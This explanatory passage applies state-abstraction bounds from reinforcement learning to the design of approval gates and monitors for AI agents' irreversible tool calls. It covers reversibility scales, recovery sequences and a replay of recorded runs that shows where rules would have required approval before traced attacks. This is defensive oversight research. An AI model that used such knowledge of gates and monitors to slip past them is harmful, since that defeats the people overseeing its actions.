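Simulations in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) support the use of finer groups when they will be reused for other tasks. The paper gives the example of a 3 × 3 grid in which an agent earns a reward by moving into the right-hand column. The best action is always to move right, so a single group of positions is enough for that task, but predicting the rewards takes three groups, one for each column. If the reward then moves to another column, whether the agent should go left or right can depend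 on its current column, which a single group doesn't record. In the simulations, groups that preserved reward predictions transferred to tasks with new rewards and transitions, while groups that preserved only good performance on the original task did not.

### Groups of nearly equal states

Exact equality is rare, so practical groupings have to tolerate small differences. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the cost of doing so when each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the Q\* values in a group differ by at most ε for every action, planning with the groups loses at most

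2ε/(1 − γ)²

of the total discounted reward. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, the maximum total is 10 and ε must be below 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100 and ε must be below 0.005. An agent that plans further ahead therefore needs much tighter groups before the theory promises anything.

For states with nearly equal rewards and transition probabilities, the bound is

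2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³.

With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 states, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000006. The condition is finer than near-equal Q\*, but its guarantee is weaker because small errors in the probabilities of many next states can add up. Both bounds describe the worst case. In simulated tasks, Abel and colleagues found that approximate groups made problems smaller with limited loss.

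The guarantee is less complete for states that share a best action and have V\* values within ε of each other. Hutter proves that the values calculated from the groups are off by at most 3ε/(1 − γ)², but leaves open whether the resulting policy must be close to optimal.

"Within ε" is also not transitive, like the 1 GB tolerance for disk space, and rounding again solves this. Abel lists a version that puts each Q\* value into a bucket of width d, which is transitive and has a loss of at most 2d/(1 − γ)² when the maximum reward is 1. A gate could use a similar method, estimating the loss from a few likely next actions, rounding each estimate, and grouping outcomes whose rounded losses all match. The loss from emptying the trash is 0 after sample 1 and 1,000 after sample 7, so any sensible rounding would separate the two outcomes. The published bounds wouldn't automatically apply, because they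 assume true Q\* values for every action, not estimates for a few.

### Options for an agent

The simplest option is to recluster at each step. After the script has run, the gate reads the actual contents of the folder and the trash, samples new predictions for the next action and groups them only by the decision they imply for that action. A gate like SafePred already makes a new prediction before every action, so most of the extra computation comes from drawing several samples.

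Experiments with a simulated taxi lend some support to changing the grouping as a task proceeds. The best action does not depend on the passenger's destination until the passenger is in the taxi. Jong and Stone detected this automatically from 25 runs of Q-learning. To guard against mistakes, they applied each grouping only inside a temporary routine, which the agent could learn to avoid where it led to bad choices. A gate for irreversible actions cannot safely learn from bad choices in this way. No published study appears to test reclustering on outcome predictions.

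Reclustering can also come too late. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own information, which it can always roll back by cutting its context, from changes to the outside world, which it can undo only in part. New predictions correct only the agent's information. If a server empties the trash every night, the contract in sample 7 may disappear before the agent makes another decision.

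Adding reversibility to the decision label would give an earlier warning. Sample 1 would be labeled "go, contract untouched", sample 7 "go, contract recoverable" and sample 8 "no-go". This gives the same three clusters as adding the decision about the trash, but doesn't require predicting that the agent will empty it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale for the reversibility of agents' tool calls, from R0, for calls that only read data, to R4, for effects such as disclosing information to outsiders. R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 allows a limited difference that the user accepts. When Sufi reviewed 148 draft labels with AI assistance, the new ratings matched 75 of them, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. This suggests that the definitions leave room for disagreement, although the review was not an independent test of accuracy.

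Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what happens next. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another person then changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved changes to separate paragraphs but could not resolve overlapping edits automatically. A prediction that an action is recoverable should therefore state the conditions, such as "as long as nobody empties the trash".

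The researchers also replayed recorded agent runs to see where different rules would require approval. One rule depended on what the agent had read earlier, so the same call could get a different label later in a run. It would have required approval before the relevant action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to an action, compared with 18 for a simple read/write rule. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times instead of 1,895. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web retrieval as a way for data to leak. The replay did not stop any agent, so it shows where the rule would require approval but doesn't measure how much harm that would prevent.

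*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out a recovery sequence for a tool call and shows it before anyone approves the call. A gate could save that sequence and refuse later actions that would break it. If the gate allowed the script because the contract could be recovered from the trash, it would then block emptying the trash until someone had restored the contract. This extension is an inference and has not been tested.

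The remaining option is to keep state clusters for monitoring and use decision clusters for the gate. Both can come from the same ten predictions, as long as f keeps every variable the verdict depends on. If the agent proposes an unexpected second action before anyone can observe the result of the first, the gate can still evaluate the new action in each predicted state. Once the result is visible, the monitor can check whether it matches any predicted state.

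Theory gives some support for keeping the finer record. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that safety conditions and value functions carry over between the original and grouped systems when the grouping preserves observations and transition probabilities. A set of sampled predictions may not meet that requirement, so the proof doesn't guarantee this arrangement would work. Lehnert and colleagues' simulations also support using finer groups for reuse, but they covered navigation and similar tasks, not gates.

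Even so, this looks like the best default of the three options, because it adds little computation and keeps differences that don't affect the current decision out of the gate's threshold. It still depends on the choice of f, since a saved record of only the shared folder can't show whether the trash still holds the contract.
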